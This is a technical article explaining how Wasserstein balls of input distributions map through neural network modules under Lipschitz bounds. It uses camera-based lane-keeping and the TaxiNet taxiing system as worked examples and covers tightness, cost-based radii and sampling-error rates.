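# Propagating Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets Through Neural Network Modules with Lipschitz Bounds

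## Distribution shift, Wasserstein distance and Lipschitz constants

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model is tested on and the inputs it receives in use. One way to account for it is to replace the single test distribution with an ambiguity set, which contains every probability distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. A common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A model's Lipschitz constant limits how much the model can magnify a difference between two inputs. Researchers in control theory and robust optimisation combine the Wasserstein distance with the Lipschitz constant to study how a model's outputs can change when its inputs shift by a limited amount.

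### A car that keeps its lane by camera

A car that steers by camera might use a neural network, f, that takes an image of the road and outputs the car's lateral offset, its signed distance in metres from the centre of the lane. A planner turns the offset into a path back to the centre, and a controller turns the path into a steering angle. The network, planner and controller are modules, meaning components of the pipeline that we can treat as functions from inputs to outputs.

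Real systems have this structure. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a car in which the lane-detection network LaneNet processes a camera image, its output yields the offset, and the controller acts on the offset. The car is unsafe once the offset reaches half the lane width. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents a controller for tight curves that needs only visual input. An older example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline and steers the aircraft as it taxis.

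TaxiNet also shows how badly a perception network can perform outside the conditions that suit it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated over 4,000 runs with random weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Almost all late-morning runs succeeded, while early-morning runs failed consistently. When the team gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failed runs succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

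Lane detectors for cars behave similarly. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, trained a detector on clear-weather footage and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of reported lanes that are real with the share of real lanes that the detector finds. It scored 0.61 on new clear-weather images, 0.47 in rain and 0.63 in fog. A detector they trained on residential streets scored 0.60 both there and on highways, but 0.41 in urban areas and 0.37 in parking lots. It would have been hard to guess from the names of the conditions that rain would lower the score by almost a quarter and fog would not lower it at all.

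A good test score also doesn't show which of two networks will perform better after a distribution shift. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on simulated roads with and without shadows, reflections, road damage and obstructing traffic. CLRNet and GANet had F1 scores of 83.4% and 83.3% on the undisturbed roads, but 73.9% and 68.6% on the disturbed roads.

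A test result is an average over the test distribution, P. Another distribution, Q, weights the same images differently and may put weight on images that have none under P. Without some assumption that connects P, Q and the network, the average under P does not bound the average under Q.

A system's own controller can cause such a change, as bad weather can. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) separates control-based shift, where the controller changes which states the system visits, from deployment shift, where the chance of a given observation in a given state differs from the earlier estimate. If a controller lets a car drift, a larger share of the car's images will show the lane's edge than in the test set, even on a dry road at noon. Both kinds of shift change the distribution of images the network receives.

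More testing helps only with conditions that somebody thought to test and guarantees nothing about the rest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) makes this point about perturbed inputs. A guarantee for a whole set of distributions instead ensures that, for every input distribution within a stated distance of P, the output distribution stays within stated limits. It would cover low sun on wet asphalt even if nobody had ever filmed it, provided that the distribution of images from that road lies within the stated distance. An engineer has to measure or assume this separately.

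### Moving one distribution onto another

Stating such a guarantee requires the distribution of the network's outputs. If an image x has distribution P, then f(x) has a distribution over offsets, called the pushforward of P through f and written f#P. It is defined by f#P(A) = P(f⁻¹(A)), which means the probability of an offset in the set A is the probability that P gives to the images that f maps into A. The pushforward is easy to compute for samples. If P puts equal weight on N images, then f#P puts equal weight on their N outputs, as Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*.

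Suppose P consists of four test images, for which the network outputs 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 metres. Then f#P has half its mass at 0 and half at 0.2. Let Q consist of the same images, except that in the fourth the shadow of a guard rail falls across the road. The car has not moved, but the network's output for this image rises to 0.6 metres. So f#Q has half its mass at 0, a quarter at 0.2 and a quarter at 0.6.

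A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has the two as its marginals. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture the distributions as two piles of sand and the coupling as a transport plan, which fixes how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. For f#P and f#Q, two numbers a and b describe every possible plan:

| Mass moved | to 0 m | to 0.2 m | to 0.6 m |
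|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 m | 1/2 − a − b | b | a |
| from 0.2 m | a + b | 1/4 − b | 1/4 − a |

The rows add up to the masses of f#P and the columns to those of f#Q. No entry may be negative, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1/4.

The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p of at least 1, takes the plan with the least average p-th power of the distance travelled, and then the p-th root of that average:

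W_p(P, Q) = ( min over couplings of the average of d(x, y)^p )^(1/p)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between an origin x and a destination y. For p = 1, the Wasserstein distance W_1 is the least average distance the mass travels, taken over all transport plans. Multiplying each mass in the table by the distance it travels and summing gives an average of 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b metres. This is smallest at a = b = 0, where the plan moves a quarter of the mass from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the rest in place, so W_1 = 0.1 m.

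For p = 2 the distances are squared, and the average becomes 0.04 + 0.24a + 0.08b square metres. The same plan minimizes this average, so W_2 = √0.04 = 0.2 m.

The W_∞ distance is the smallest maximum distance that mass travels under any transport plan. It depends on the longest move rather than the average. The mass at 0.6 must come from 0 or 0.2, so it travels at least 0.4 m. The plan above moves no mass farther than that, so W_∞ = 0.4 m.

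The three values rise with p. Kuhn and colleagues prove that W_p never decreases as p grows and that W_∞ is its limit. A larger p gives more weight to the longest distances that mass moves and less to how much mass moves that far. If the shadow appeared in one image out of forty, W_1 would drop from 0.1 to 0.01 m and W_2 from 0.2 to about 0.06 m, while W_∞ would stay at 0.4 m.

### Ambiguity sets

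An ambiguity set, or Wasserstein ball, has a centre and a radius. The centre is a nominal distribution P, usually the one behind the test data, and the radius ε is a distance. The ball contains every distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. In the example, the W_1 ball of radius 0.1 m around f#P just contains f#Q, and the W_2 ball of the same radius does not. (Aolaritei and colleagues state the radius as a transport cost. With squared distance as the cost, their radius is the square of the one here.)

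The order p determines how far a small fraction of the outputs can move within the ambiguity set. A W_1 ball of radius 0.1 m contains distributions in which 1% of the outputs have moved by 10 m, because 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A W_∞ ball of the same radius contains only distributions reachable by moving all mass at most 0.1 m. This difference matters for a car, since a rare error of 10 m is worse than a constant error of 0.1 m.

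If the only concern is that the test set is a finite sample, the radius can be set using statistical bounds. Kuhn and colleagues cite sharp bounds on how quickly the distribution of N independent samples approaches the distribution that produced them. These bounds do not cover a change of season or city. An engineer setting a radius for such a change needs data from the new conditions or a judgement about how far they can depart from the old ones.

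The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. An ambiguity set based on it contains only distributions with no mass where the centre has none. Because f#Q has mass at 0.6 metres and f#P does not, such a set around f#P excludes f#Q at every finite radius, however small the share of shadowed images.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

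‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The norm on the left measures differences between outputs, and the norm on the right measures differences between inputs. L depends on the choice of both norms. It also has units, which for the lane network are metres of offset per unit of image distance.

The shadowed image shows how much the choice matters. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels, the resolution that Zhang and colleagues used, is a list of about 2.76 million numbers. Suppose that these numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that the shadow changes 6,400 of them by 0.5 each. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then 0.5 × √6,400 = 40. The network's output moved by 0.4 m, so L is at least 0.4/40 = 0.01 metres per unit. With the maximum norm, which records only the largest change in any single number, the images are 0.5 apart and L is at least 0.8 metres per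 unit. Scaling the numbers from 0 to 255 instead would divide both lower bounds by 255. Because the network is the same in every case, a Lipschitz constant can be interpreted only if its norms and scale are also given.

For a linear map x ↦ Wx with Euclidean norms on both sides, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the matrix W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Adding a fixed vector b doesn't change the constant, since b cancels in the difference between two outputs. For example, according to *SAVER* (2024), the TaxiNet controller's steering angle is −0.74 times the offset minus 0.44 times the heading angle. This is a matrix with one row, whose only singular value is the length of the row, √(0.74² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.86. With the maximum norm on the inputs, the constant is 0.74 + 0.44 = 1.18, because offset and heading can then both change by a full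 unit at once. The constant also depends on the units. If the heading is in degrees, as the starting angle in the experiment is, converting it to radians raises both the 0.44 coefficient and the Euclidean constant to about 25, although the aircraft steers exactly as before.

Most neural networks alternate linear layers with a simple nonlinear function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Two positive numbers stay the same distance apart, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer together. The constant is also 1 for vectors in any of the usual norms, since ReLU acts on each entry separately.

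The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is therefore easy to bound. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Finding a useful upper bound for the whole network is harder.

### The propagation question

Suppose an engineer knows f#P from testing the lane network, has chosen a radius ε for the ball of image distributions around P, and has an upper bound on L. On the road, the planner could receive offsets distributed as f#Q for any Q in that ball. The planner's designer wants a ball around f#P, with a radius in metres, that is guaranteed to contain every such f#Q.

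That radius cannot simply be ε, even when inputs and outputs have the same units. Aolaritei and colleagues give two counterexamples. A function that outputs zero for every input maps the whole input ball to a single distribution, so a ball of radius ε is far too large. A function that doubles its input spreads the distributions out, so radius ε is too small. The output radius therefore has to depend on f, and we need to find how large it must be given only ε and L.

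## How a ball of input distributions maps to a ball of output distributions

If an input distribution lies within ε of P, its output distribution lies within Lε of f#P. No smaller output radius is large enough for every function with Lipschitz constant L, but for a particular network the ball of radius Lε can be far larger than necessary.

### The propagation inequality

The result rests on an inequality that holds for any two input distributions P and Q:

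W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ L · W_p(P, Q)

*Wasserstein Sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (Ernst, Pichler and Sprungk, 2020) proves a slightly more general version for differential equations with random inputs. The proof turns a transport plan for the inputs into a transport plan for the outputs.

1. Take a coupling of P and Q with the least average cost, so that the average of ‖x − y‖^p over its pairs (x, y) equals W_p(P, Q)^p. Such a coupling exists on every complete and separable space, which includes the space of images.
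2. Apply f to both members of each pair. Then f(x) has distribution f#P and f(y) has distribution f#Q, so the new pairs form a coupling of the two output distributions. Wherever the old plan moves mass from x to y, the new plan moves the same mass from f(x) to f(y).
3. Compare the costs. By the definition of L, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^p is at most L^p ‖x − y‖^p for each pair, so the new plan has an average cost of at most L^p · W_p(P, Q)^p. The cheapest plan for the outputs costs no more than this one. Taking the p-th root gives the inequality.

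The same argument works for W_∞, since a transport plan that moves no mass farther than ε becomes one that moves no mass farther than Lε. In every case, L must be defined with the same norms as the two Wasserstein distances, so a constant for the maximum norm does not apply to a ball of image distributions defined with the Euclidean norm.

In the lane example, P consists of four test images, and Q replaces the fourth with a shadowed version at a Euclidean distance of 40. The optimal transport plan moves this quarter of the mass and leaves the rest in place, so W_1(P, Q) = 10. Suppose L is 0.01 metres per unit, the smallest value compatible with the shadow's effect. The inequality then limits W_1 between the output distributions to 0.1 m. For p = 2, if the other test images lie more than 40 away from the fourth, the input distance is 20 and the limit is 0.2 m. Both limits equal the actual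 output distances because mass moves only between two images whose outputs differ by as much as L allows.

The statement about balls follows at once. Write B_r(P) for the ball of radius r around P, and f#B_ε(P) for the set of output distributions that f produces from the distributions in B_ε(P). Every Q in B_ε(P) satisfies W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε, so W_p(f#P, f#Q) ≤ Lε. Therefore

f#B_ε(P) ⊆ B_{Lε}(f#P).

An engineer finds the centre of the output ball by running the test images through the network, and its radius by multiplying the input radius by L. A smaller radius would not work in general. For example, the function f(x) = Lx multiplies every distance by exactly L, and Aolaritei and colleagues prove that it maps the input ball of radius ε onto the whole ball of radius Lε.

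### Where the constant has to hold

A distribution in a W_p ball with finite p can place a little mass very far from P. Step 3 applies L to every pair in the plan, so L has to be valid for all possible inputs. (A constant that is valid only in one region can still give a bound, but only with an additional term for the mass outside it.)

Some functions have no such constant. Ernst and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. If P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q is the same distribution shifted to a positive mean m, their W_2 distance is m. The means of the two output distributions differ by √e · (e^m − 1), and the W_2 distance between the outputs is at least this difference. The difference is about 2.8 for m = 1 and 243 for m = 5, and it grows exponentially, so no fixed multiple of m can bound the output distance. The square root has no such constant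 either, because it is infinitely steep at zero. However, |√x − √y| never exceeds √|x − y|, so the general version of the theorem bounds the output distance by the square root of the input distance.

For images, the Lipschitz constant only needs to hold for inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1, because every distribution of images puts all its mass there.

Measuring shift by total variation would avoid the need for L. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and Ernst and colleagues show that no function can increase it. In the lane example it is 1/4 for both the inputs and the outputs. But it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions have no outcomes in common. Two recordings of the same road will hardly ever share an identical image, so their total variation distance is almost always 1,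 even if the images look the same to a driver. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the images are, but to use it the engineer has to know how much the network can magnify small differences.

### Modules with internal randomness

Some modules give different outputs for the same input, such as a camera with sensor noise or a planner that chooses among candidate paths at random. Such a module is a function f(x, w), where w is noise that is independent of the input and has the same distribution in testing and in use.

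The proof still works if the two copies of the module share their noise. We draw a pair (x, y) from the optimal coupling and a single w, then compute f(x, w) and f(y, w). Each output has the correct distribution because w is independent of its input. If x ↦ f(x, w) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every w, the two outputs differ by at most L‖x − y‖, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

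The bound holds even though the test run and the drive on the road do not share their noise, because the Wasserstein distance depends only on the two output distributions, and every coupling of them gives an upper bound. Giving each copy independent noise also gives a valid bound, but a looser one. Suppose a module adds either 0.1 or −0.1 m with equal probability, and P and Q are equal. The output distributions are then equal too, and shared noise gives the correct distance of zero. With independent noise, the outputs differ by 0.2 m half of the time, which gives a W_1 bound of 0.1 m.

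Aolaritei and colleagues use this argument to prove that adding the same independent noise to two distributions never increases the Wasserstein distance between them. They also treat noise that multiplies the input. In general, if the Lipschitz constant L(w) depends on the noise w, the p-th root of the average of L(w)^p replaces L in the bound for W_p. For example, if a faulty amplifier multiplies its input by 10 in 1% of cases and leaves it unchanged otherwise, the factor is 1.09 for W_1, about 1.41 for W_2 and 10 for W_∞.

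The outputs need to stay close only on average over the noise. Suppose a detector draws w uniformly from [0, 1] and outputs 1 if w < s(x) and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 with probability s(x). For a fixed w, the output jumps between 0 and 1 as x changes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. But if x and y use the same w, their outputs differ with probability |s(x) − s(y)|, so the W_1 inequality holds with the Lipschitz constant of s. The W_2 inequality can fail for every finite constant because the average squared difference is also |s(x) − s(y)|. If s changes at a steady rate between x and y, the square root of this difference exceeds any fixed multiple of ‖x − y‖ when x and y are close enough.

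Suppose the module outputs f(x) + w, where the noise w is independent of x and its distribution can also shift, up to a distance η from the nominal one. The output radius is then Lε + η. This follows from the triangle inequality if we change the input distribution first and then the noise distribution.

### When the radius is a cost

Aolaritei and colleagues state the radius as a transport cost, which is an average p-th power of distance, so the factor for their balls is L^p. This factor appears in step 3 of the proof, before the root is taken.

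Their example is f(x) = 2x, with squared distance as the cost and all the mass of P at 0. If the input radius is 0.01 m², the ball contains the distribution with all its mass at 0.1 m. f moves that mass to 0.2 m, a squared distance of 0.04 m² from the centre, so the output radius must be four times the input radius. If an engineer multiplied the input radius by the Lipschitz constant L = 2 instead, the new radius of 0.02 m² would allow all the mass to move by only about 0.14 m. The output ball would then exclude a distribution that can occur, and the guarantee would fail. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (2023), a companion paper by Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler, repeats the warning.

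| Radius stated as | Correct factor | Result of the wrong factor if L > 1 | Result of the wrong factor if L < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance | L | L^p makes the ball too large | L^p makes the ball too small |
| p-th power of distance | L^p | L makes the ball too small | L makes the ball too large |

For the lane network, a W_2 radius of 20 and L = 0.01 metres per unit give an output radius of 0.2 m. If the ball is defined by W_2² instead, the input radius is 400, and multiplying it by L² = 0.0001 gives 0.04 m², whose square root is again 0.2 m. Multiplying the W_2 radius by L² would give 0.002, a hundred times too small. This error is visible in the units, because L²ε is not in metres. With L in millimetres per unit, the same mistake would give 2,000, ten times too large.

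### Why the output ball can be too large

For a given network and P, the ball of radius Lε can overstate how far the output distribution can move. It can also extend in directions in which the outputs cannot move.

The output ball's radius is sometimes too large only because the engineer does not know the exact value of L. For example, a function that outputs zero for every input has L = 0, so the output ball has radius 0 and contains only the one distribution that occurs. But if the engineer has established only that L is at most 1, the output ball has radius ε and contains infinitely many distributions that cannot occur.

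Even the true Lipschitz constant can overstate how far the output distribution moves. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams et al., 2025) illustrates this with the sigmoid function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 0.25, so L = 0.25. Suppose that all the mass of P lies at x = 5, where the curve is almost flat. Mass must travel several units to reach the steep part, and |f(x) − f(5)| is at most 0.13 |x − 5| for every x. The output distribution therefore moves by at most 0.13ε, about half of what the Lipschitz bound allows.

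The bound can also be loose because the plan in step 2 need not be optimal for the outputs. Suppose that in half of the test images the road is dry and the car is centred, and in the other half the road is wet and the car is 0.4 m off centre. In deployment, the car is centred in the wet images and off centre in the dry ones. A network that estimates every offset correctly has the same output distribution in testing and deployment, so the output distance is zero, but Lε is positive because the image distributions differ.

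Aolaritei and colleagues prove that, for two known distributions P and Q, W_p(f#P, f#Q)^p equals the least average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^p over all couplings of P and Q. The formula holds because every coupling of f#P and f#Q comes from some coupling of P and Q. Such an input coupling can be constructed by drawing a pair of outputs from the output coupling, then drawing x from P conditional on f(x) being the first output and y from Q conditional on f(y) being the second. The Lipschitz bound replaces ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ with L‖x − y‖ in the formula, and this replacement causes all of the slack in the examples above where L is known exactly.

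An output ball with the smallest valid radius can still contain distributions that the module cannot produce. Aolaritei and colleagues consider the diagonal matrix with entries n, 0, …, 0, Euclidean distance as the transport cost, and a P with all its mass at the origin. For n = 2, the matrix doubles the first input and replaces the second with zero, so L = 2. With ε = 0.1, the output radius is 0.2. This is the smallest valid radius, since moving all the input mass by 0.1 along the first axis moves the output by 0.2. But the ball also contains the distribution with all its mass at (0, 0.2), although the second output is always zero. If the next module is sensitive to its second input, its designer has to allow for errors that never occur. The problem grows with n, because the ball includes distributions in which the other n − 1 outputs move by nε on average.

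Noise can also make some distributions in the output ball unreachable. Suppose a module adds 0.9 or 1.1 to its input with equal probability, and P has all its mass at 1. The output is then 1.9 or 2.1 with equal probability. The W_1 ball of radius 0.1 around this output distribution contains the distribution with all its mass at 2, but no input distribution can produce it because the noise always spreads the output over at least two values.

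Aolaritei and colleagues measured the effect of this looseness in a planning problem. They steered a two-dimensional linear system to a target square in ten steps, using five recorded noise sequences, and compared the control effort, the sum of the squared control inputs. Relative to a plan that treated the five sequences as the true distribution, exact propagation of the ball raised the effort by 8.5% at a radius of 0.1 and by 14.9% at a radius of 0.3. Propagation with the Lipschitz constant raised it by 29.3%. When they moved the centre and left the radius unchanged, the problem had no solution. The Lipschitz plan was feasible but used more effort than necessary because it guarded against distributions that could not occur.

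### Functions with an exactly known image

Aolaritei and colleagues obtain exact results by changing how the output ball measures distance and leaving its radius alone. They allow any transport cost c(x, y) in place of ‖x − y‖^p, which makes the ball an optimal-transport ball. Their results depend on the type of function:

| Function | Image of the ball with cost c and radius ε around P |
|---|---|
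| Invertible | Equals the ball around f#P with radius ε and cost c(f⁻¹(y₁), f⁻¹(y₂)) |
| Injective (different inputs always give different outputs) | Lies inside such a ball, where f⁻¹ recovers the input from each output that f can produce |
| Surjective (every output has at least one input) | Lies inside such a ball if f⁻¹ picks one input for each output and this choice satisfies a condition on the cost |
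| Linear and surjective | Equals the ball with cost c(A†(y₁ − y₂)), under conditions on c |
| Any other linear function | Lies inside the ball with cost c(A†(y₁ − y₂)) |

For an invertible function, the transport cost between two outputs equals the cost between the corresponding inputs. With f(x) = 2x and squared distance, the output cost is (y₁/2 − y₂/2)², a quarter of the squared distance between the outputs, so limiting this cost to ε limits the squared distance to 4ε. The function can also change the shape of the ball. If it multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 0.1, a ball of radius ε in Euclidean distance maps to a ball in which all the mass can move by 2ε in the first direction but only by 0.1ε in the second. The Lipschitz ball would allow 2ε in both.

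For an injective function, the ball can contain distributions that no input produces. Aolaritei and colleagues give the example f(x) = (x, 0), with an inverse that returns the first coordinate. The transport cost then ignores the second coordinate, so moving all the mass from (0, 0) to (0, 1) has zero cost. The ball around the point mass at (0, 0) therefore contains the point mass at (0, 1) at every radius, although the second coordinate of f(x) is always zero. The Lipschitz ball is better here because it limits how far the second coordinate can move.

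For a linear map x ↦ Ax, the pseudoinverse A† gives the shortest input change that produces a given output change. The result for surjective linear maps requires that the cost depend only on the difference between the two points, and that adding a perpendicular vector to this difference never lower the cost. Every increasing function of the Euclidean distance meets both conditions. The maximum norm does not meet the second. For example, (1, 0.2) has norm 1, but adding the perpendicular vector (−0.1, 0.5) gives (0.9, 0.7), which has norm 0.9.

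The image is then exact because every distribution in the output ball comes from a distribution in the input ball. To construct it, we take a transport plan from the center of the output ball to the chosen output distribution. Wherever the plan changes an output by d, we add A†d to the corresponding input. The resulting input distribution lies within the original ball, and A maps it to the chosen output distribution.

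The TaxiNet controller is a map of this kind. It computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of offset and heading, and its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is about 0.86. A† divides a change in steering angle by 0.86, so the image of a ball of radius ε is exactly the ball of radius 0.86ε, and the Lipschitz bound is tight. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) uses the same kind of result to reduce a ball of multi-dimensional distributions to a ball of distributions on the real line.

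The diagonal matrix with a single non-zero entry is not surjective, because most of its outputs are always zero. The cost c(A†(y₁ − y₂)) does not depend on these outputs, so the corresponding ball does not constrain them. Dropping them leaves a surjective map, which sends the input ball exactly onto the ball of radius nε on the line.

The result for surjective linear maps can fail to be exact when the inputs come from a limited set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, although Aolaritei and colleagues state that it remains exact. Take an image with two pixels, let f subtract the second pixel from the first, and let P put all its mass on the black image (0, 0). Under the formula, raising the output from 0 to 1 takes an input change of (0.5, −0.5), which has length √0.5 ≈ 0.71. But this change would make the second pixel negative. The only valid image with an output of 1 is (1,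 0), at a distance of 1 from the black image. At a radius of 0.8, the output ball therefore contains a distribution that the input ball cannot produce. The output ball still contains every distribution that the input ball can produce, so the formula is safe to use but not exact.

### Deep networks that compress images

The exact results do not cover the lane network, which reduces about 2.76 million numbers to one. The network is not linear, and it has no inverse because many images give the same offset. The results cannot be applied layer by layer either. A linear layer may satisfy the conditions, but ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and never outputs a negative number, so it is neither injective nor surjective.

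The result for surjective functions might still apply if we consider only offsets the network can output. It requires choosing one representative image for each offset so that, for every pair of offsets, the two representatives are as close together as any two images with those offsets. For a weighted sum of the pixels with no limits on their values, the representatives can lie on a line perpendicular to the sets of equal output. For f(x) = ‖x‖, another example from Aolaritei and colleagues, they can lie on a ray from the origin. We have no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such an arrangement in a deep network. Even if one existed, the result would only show that the output distributions lie inside a ball.

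Aolaritei and colleagues have one result that holds for every function. If the input ball uses the distance between f(x) and f(y) as its transport cost, f maps it into the ordinary output ball of the same radius. But to check whether the distribution of images from a new road lies in such an input ball, the engineer would need the network's outputs on that road, which the guarantee is meant to predict. Aolaritei and colleagues leave noisy nonlinear systems to future research because they could not extend their results for linear systems without Lipschitz bounds.

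According to Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, finding the greatest distance between f#P and f#Q over all Q in the ball is "still an open question" when f is nonlinear. This is hard because the distance for each Q is a minimum over couplings. If all the mass of P lies at one point, each Q has only one coupling with P, and the problem reduces to finding the largest expected value over a Wasserstein ball, for which standard methods exist. When P is instead spread over a test set of thousands of images, the optimal coupling can change whenever Q does.

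Their paper offers an upper bound instead. It replaces P with a distribution on finitely many points c₁, …, c_N, where the point c_k has probability π_k. If P is a finite test set, the test images can serve as these points and the replacement adds no error. For each point, the method finds two non-negative numbers α_k and β_k such that, for every input x,

‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^p ≤ α_k ‖x − c_k‖^p + β_k.

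The output radius is then at most (α_max · ε^p + Σ π_k β_k)^(1/p), where α_max is the largest α_k. Setting every α_k to L^p and every β_k to zero gives the Lipschitz bound. The advantage over that bound comes from points where f is steep but the probability π_k is small. We can set α_k = 0 there and use a larger β_k, because the sum weights β_k by π_k.

For example, let f be the sigmoid function, let P have 99% of its mass at 5 and 1% at 0, and let p = 2 and ε = 1. For the point at 5, α = 0.13² and β = 0 satisfy the inequality. For the point at 0, α = 0 and β = 0.25 satisfy it, because the sigmoid never differs from f(0) = 0.5 by more than 0.5. The new bound is √(0.13² + 0.01 · 0.25) ≈ 0.14, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 0.25.

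Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues report that their bound can be orders of magnitude smaller than the Lipschitz bound, though the two are equal for linear functions. However, α_k and β_k must hold for every input, and the method computes them by dividing the input space into regions. The benchmarks include a ten-dimensional neural-network model, but a camera image has far more dimensions.

The simple bound remains in use because it is quick to compute. In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) present a robot motion planner that has to propagate a ball for every candidate movement. They chose the radius Lε over the tighter bound for its speed, but acknowledge that the resulting balls may be larger than necessary.

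## How small the constant must be for the guarantee to say anything

The output radius is r = Lε, so the Lipschitz constant L can be at most the largest useful r divided by ε. The value of ε depends on how much conditions in use differ from those in testing, while the largest useful r is set by the accuracy the planner needs. For camera images and a planner that tolerates errors of about half a metre, L has to be far below 1 metre per unit of image distance.

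### Sampling error in the input radius

An engineer does not have the test distribution P itself, only N images drawn from it. The centre of the ball is then the empirical distribution P_N, which gives each image a weight of 1/N. By the triangle inequality,

W_p(P_N, Q) ≤ W_p(P_N, P) + W_p(P, Q).

The first term on the right is the sampling error and the second is the shift between testing and use, so a safe ε has to cover both.

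Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* that the average sampling error in d dimensions shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/d) if d is greater than 2p and the distribution has light enough tails. They also showed that no faster rate holds for all such distributions. For example, the error shrinks no faster for the uniform distribution on a cube. If we divide the cube into N equal smaller cubes, their sides are proportional to N^(−1/d), and about 37% of them contain no sample when N is large. Every transport plan must move most of the mass in these empty cubes a distance of at least order N^(−1/d) to reach a sample.

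At this rate, halving the sampling error takes 2^d times as many samples, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. For d = 20, that is 1,048,576 times as many, so an engineer with 10,000 images would need about 10 billion. Recording that many at 30 frames a second would take about eleven years, and longer in practice because consecutive frames are not independent.

The constants in the sampling bound matter too. Fournier (2022) calculated them in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* for distributions on a ball of diameter 1. For d = 20 and the Euclidean norm, the average W_1 sampling error is at most 6.00/N^(1/20). With a million samples this bound is 3.0, which is vacuous because the error can't exceed the ball's diameter. The bound drops below 1 only at about 4 × 10^15 samples. The true error is smaller, but still too large to be useful. For the uniform distribution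 on the ball, Fournier gives a lower bound of about 0.49/N^(1/20) for large N, which is about a quarter of the diameter at a million samples.

A camera image contains far more than 20 numbers, but they depend on one another. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, proved that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution, which can be much lower than the number of pixels. If images varied only with the car's position, its heading and the height of the sun, their intrinsic dimension would be three. Weed and Bach also proved that the lower bound applies to every centre with at most N points, so choosing the test images more cleverly does not improve the rate.

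Sensor noise gives the distribution as many dimensions as there are pixels, but weak noise has little effect on the convergence rate at realistic sample sizes. If the noise-free images form a 20-dimensional set and noise moves each image by at most 1% of the largest distance between images, Weed and Bach's result guarantees the 20-dimensional rate up to about 3 × 10^30 samples, under mild conditions on the set. The bound falls faster for clustered images. If the images come from 100 places, and those from each place differ from a central image by at most 1% of the largest distance, the average W_1 error with N images is at most 12 · √(100/N) times the largest distance, for N up to 250,000. Quadrupling N within this range halves the bound, but at 250,000 images it is still 0.24 times the largest distance.

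Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of road images, and 20 may be too low. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which each image has 150,528 numbers. At 26 dimensions, halving the error takes 67 million times as many samples. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later work found such maximum-likelihood estimates to be much too low. It cites a newer method that gives 66 dimensions for small images of a handwritten 1 and 152 for a handwritten 9. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes direct estimation for natural images as difficult and uses artificial image sets with known dimensions of 10 and 100 in its experiment.

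For W_∞, the sampling error need not shrink at all. Suppose P is half daytime images and half night-time images. A sample of 10,000 might contain 5,040 daytime images, so 0.4% of the mass must move from day to night. The W_∞ distance is then at least the gap between the two groups, however small the surplus. Fournier and Guillin use a similar example to show that the average of W_p^p can shrink no faster than N^(−1/2), which for W_2 means a rate of about N^(−1/4).

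### Measuring the sampling error at the output

The sampling error does not have to be multiplied by L. If the test images played no part in training or choosing the network, its outputs on them are independent samples from f#P. Applying the triangle inequality to the output distributions gives

W_p(f#P_N, f#Q) ≤ W_p(f#P_N, f#P) + L · W_p(P, Q).

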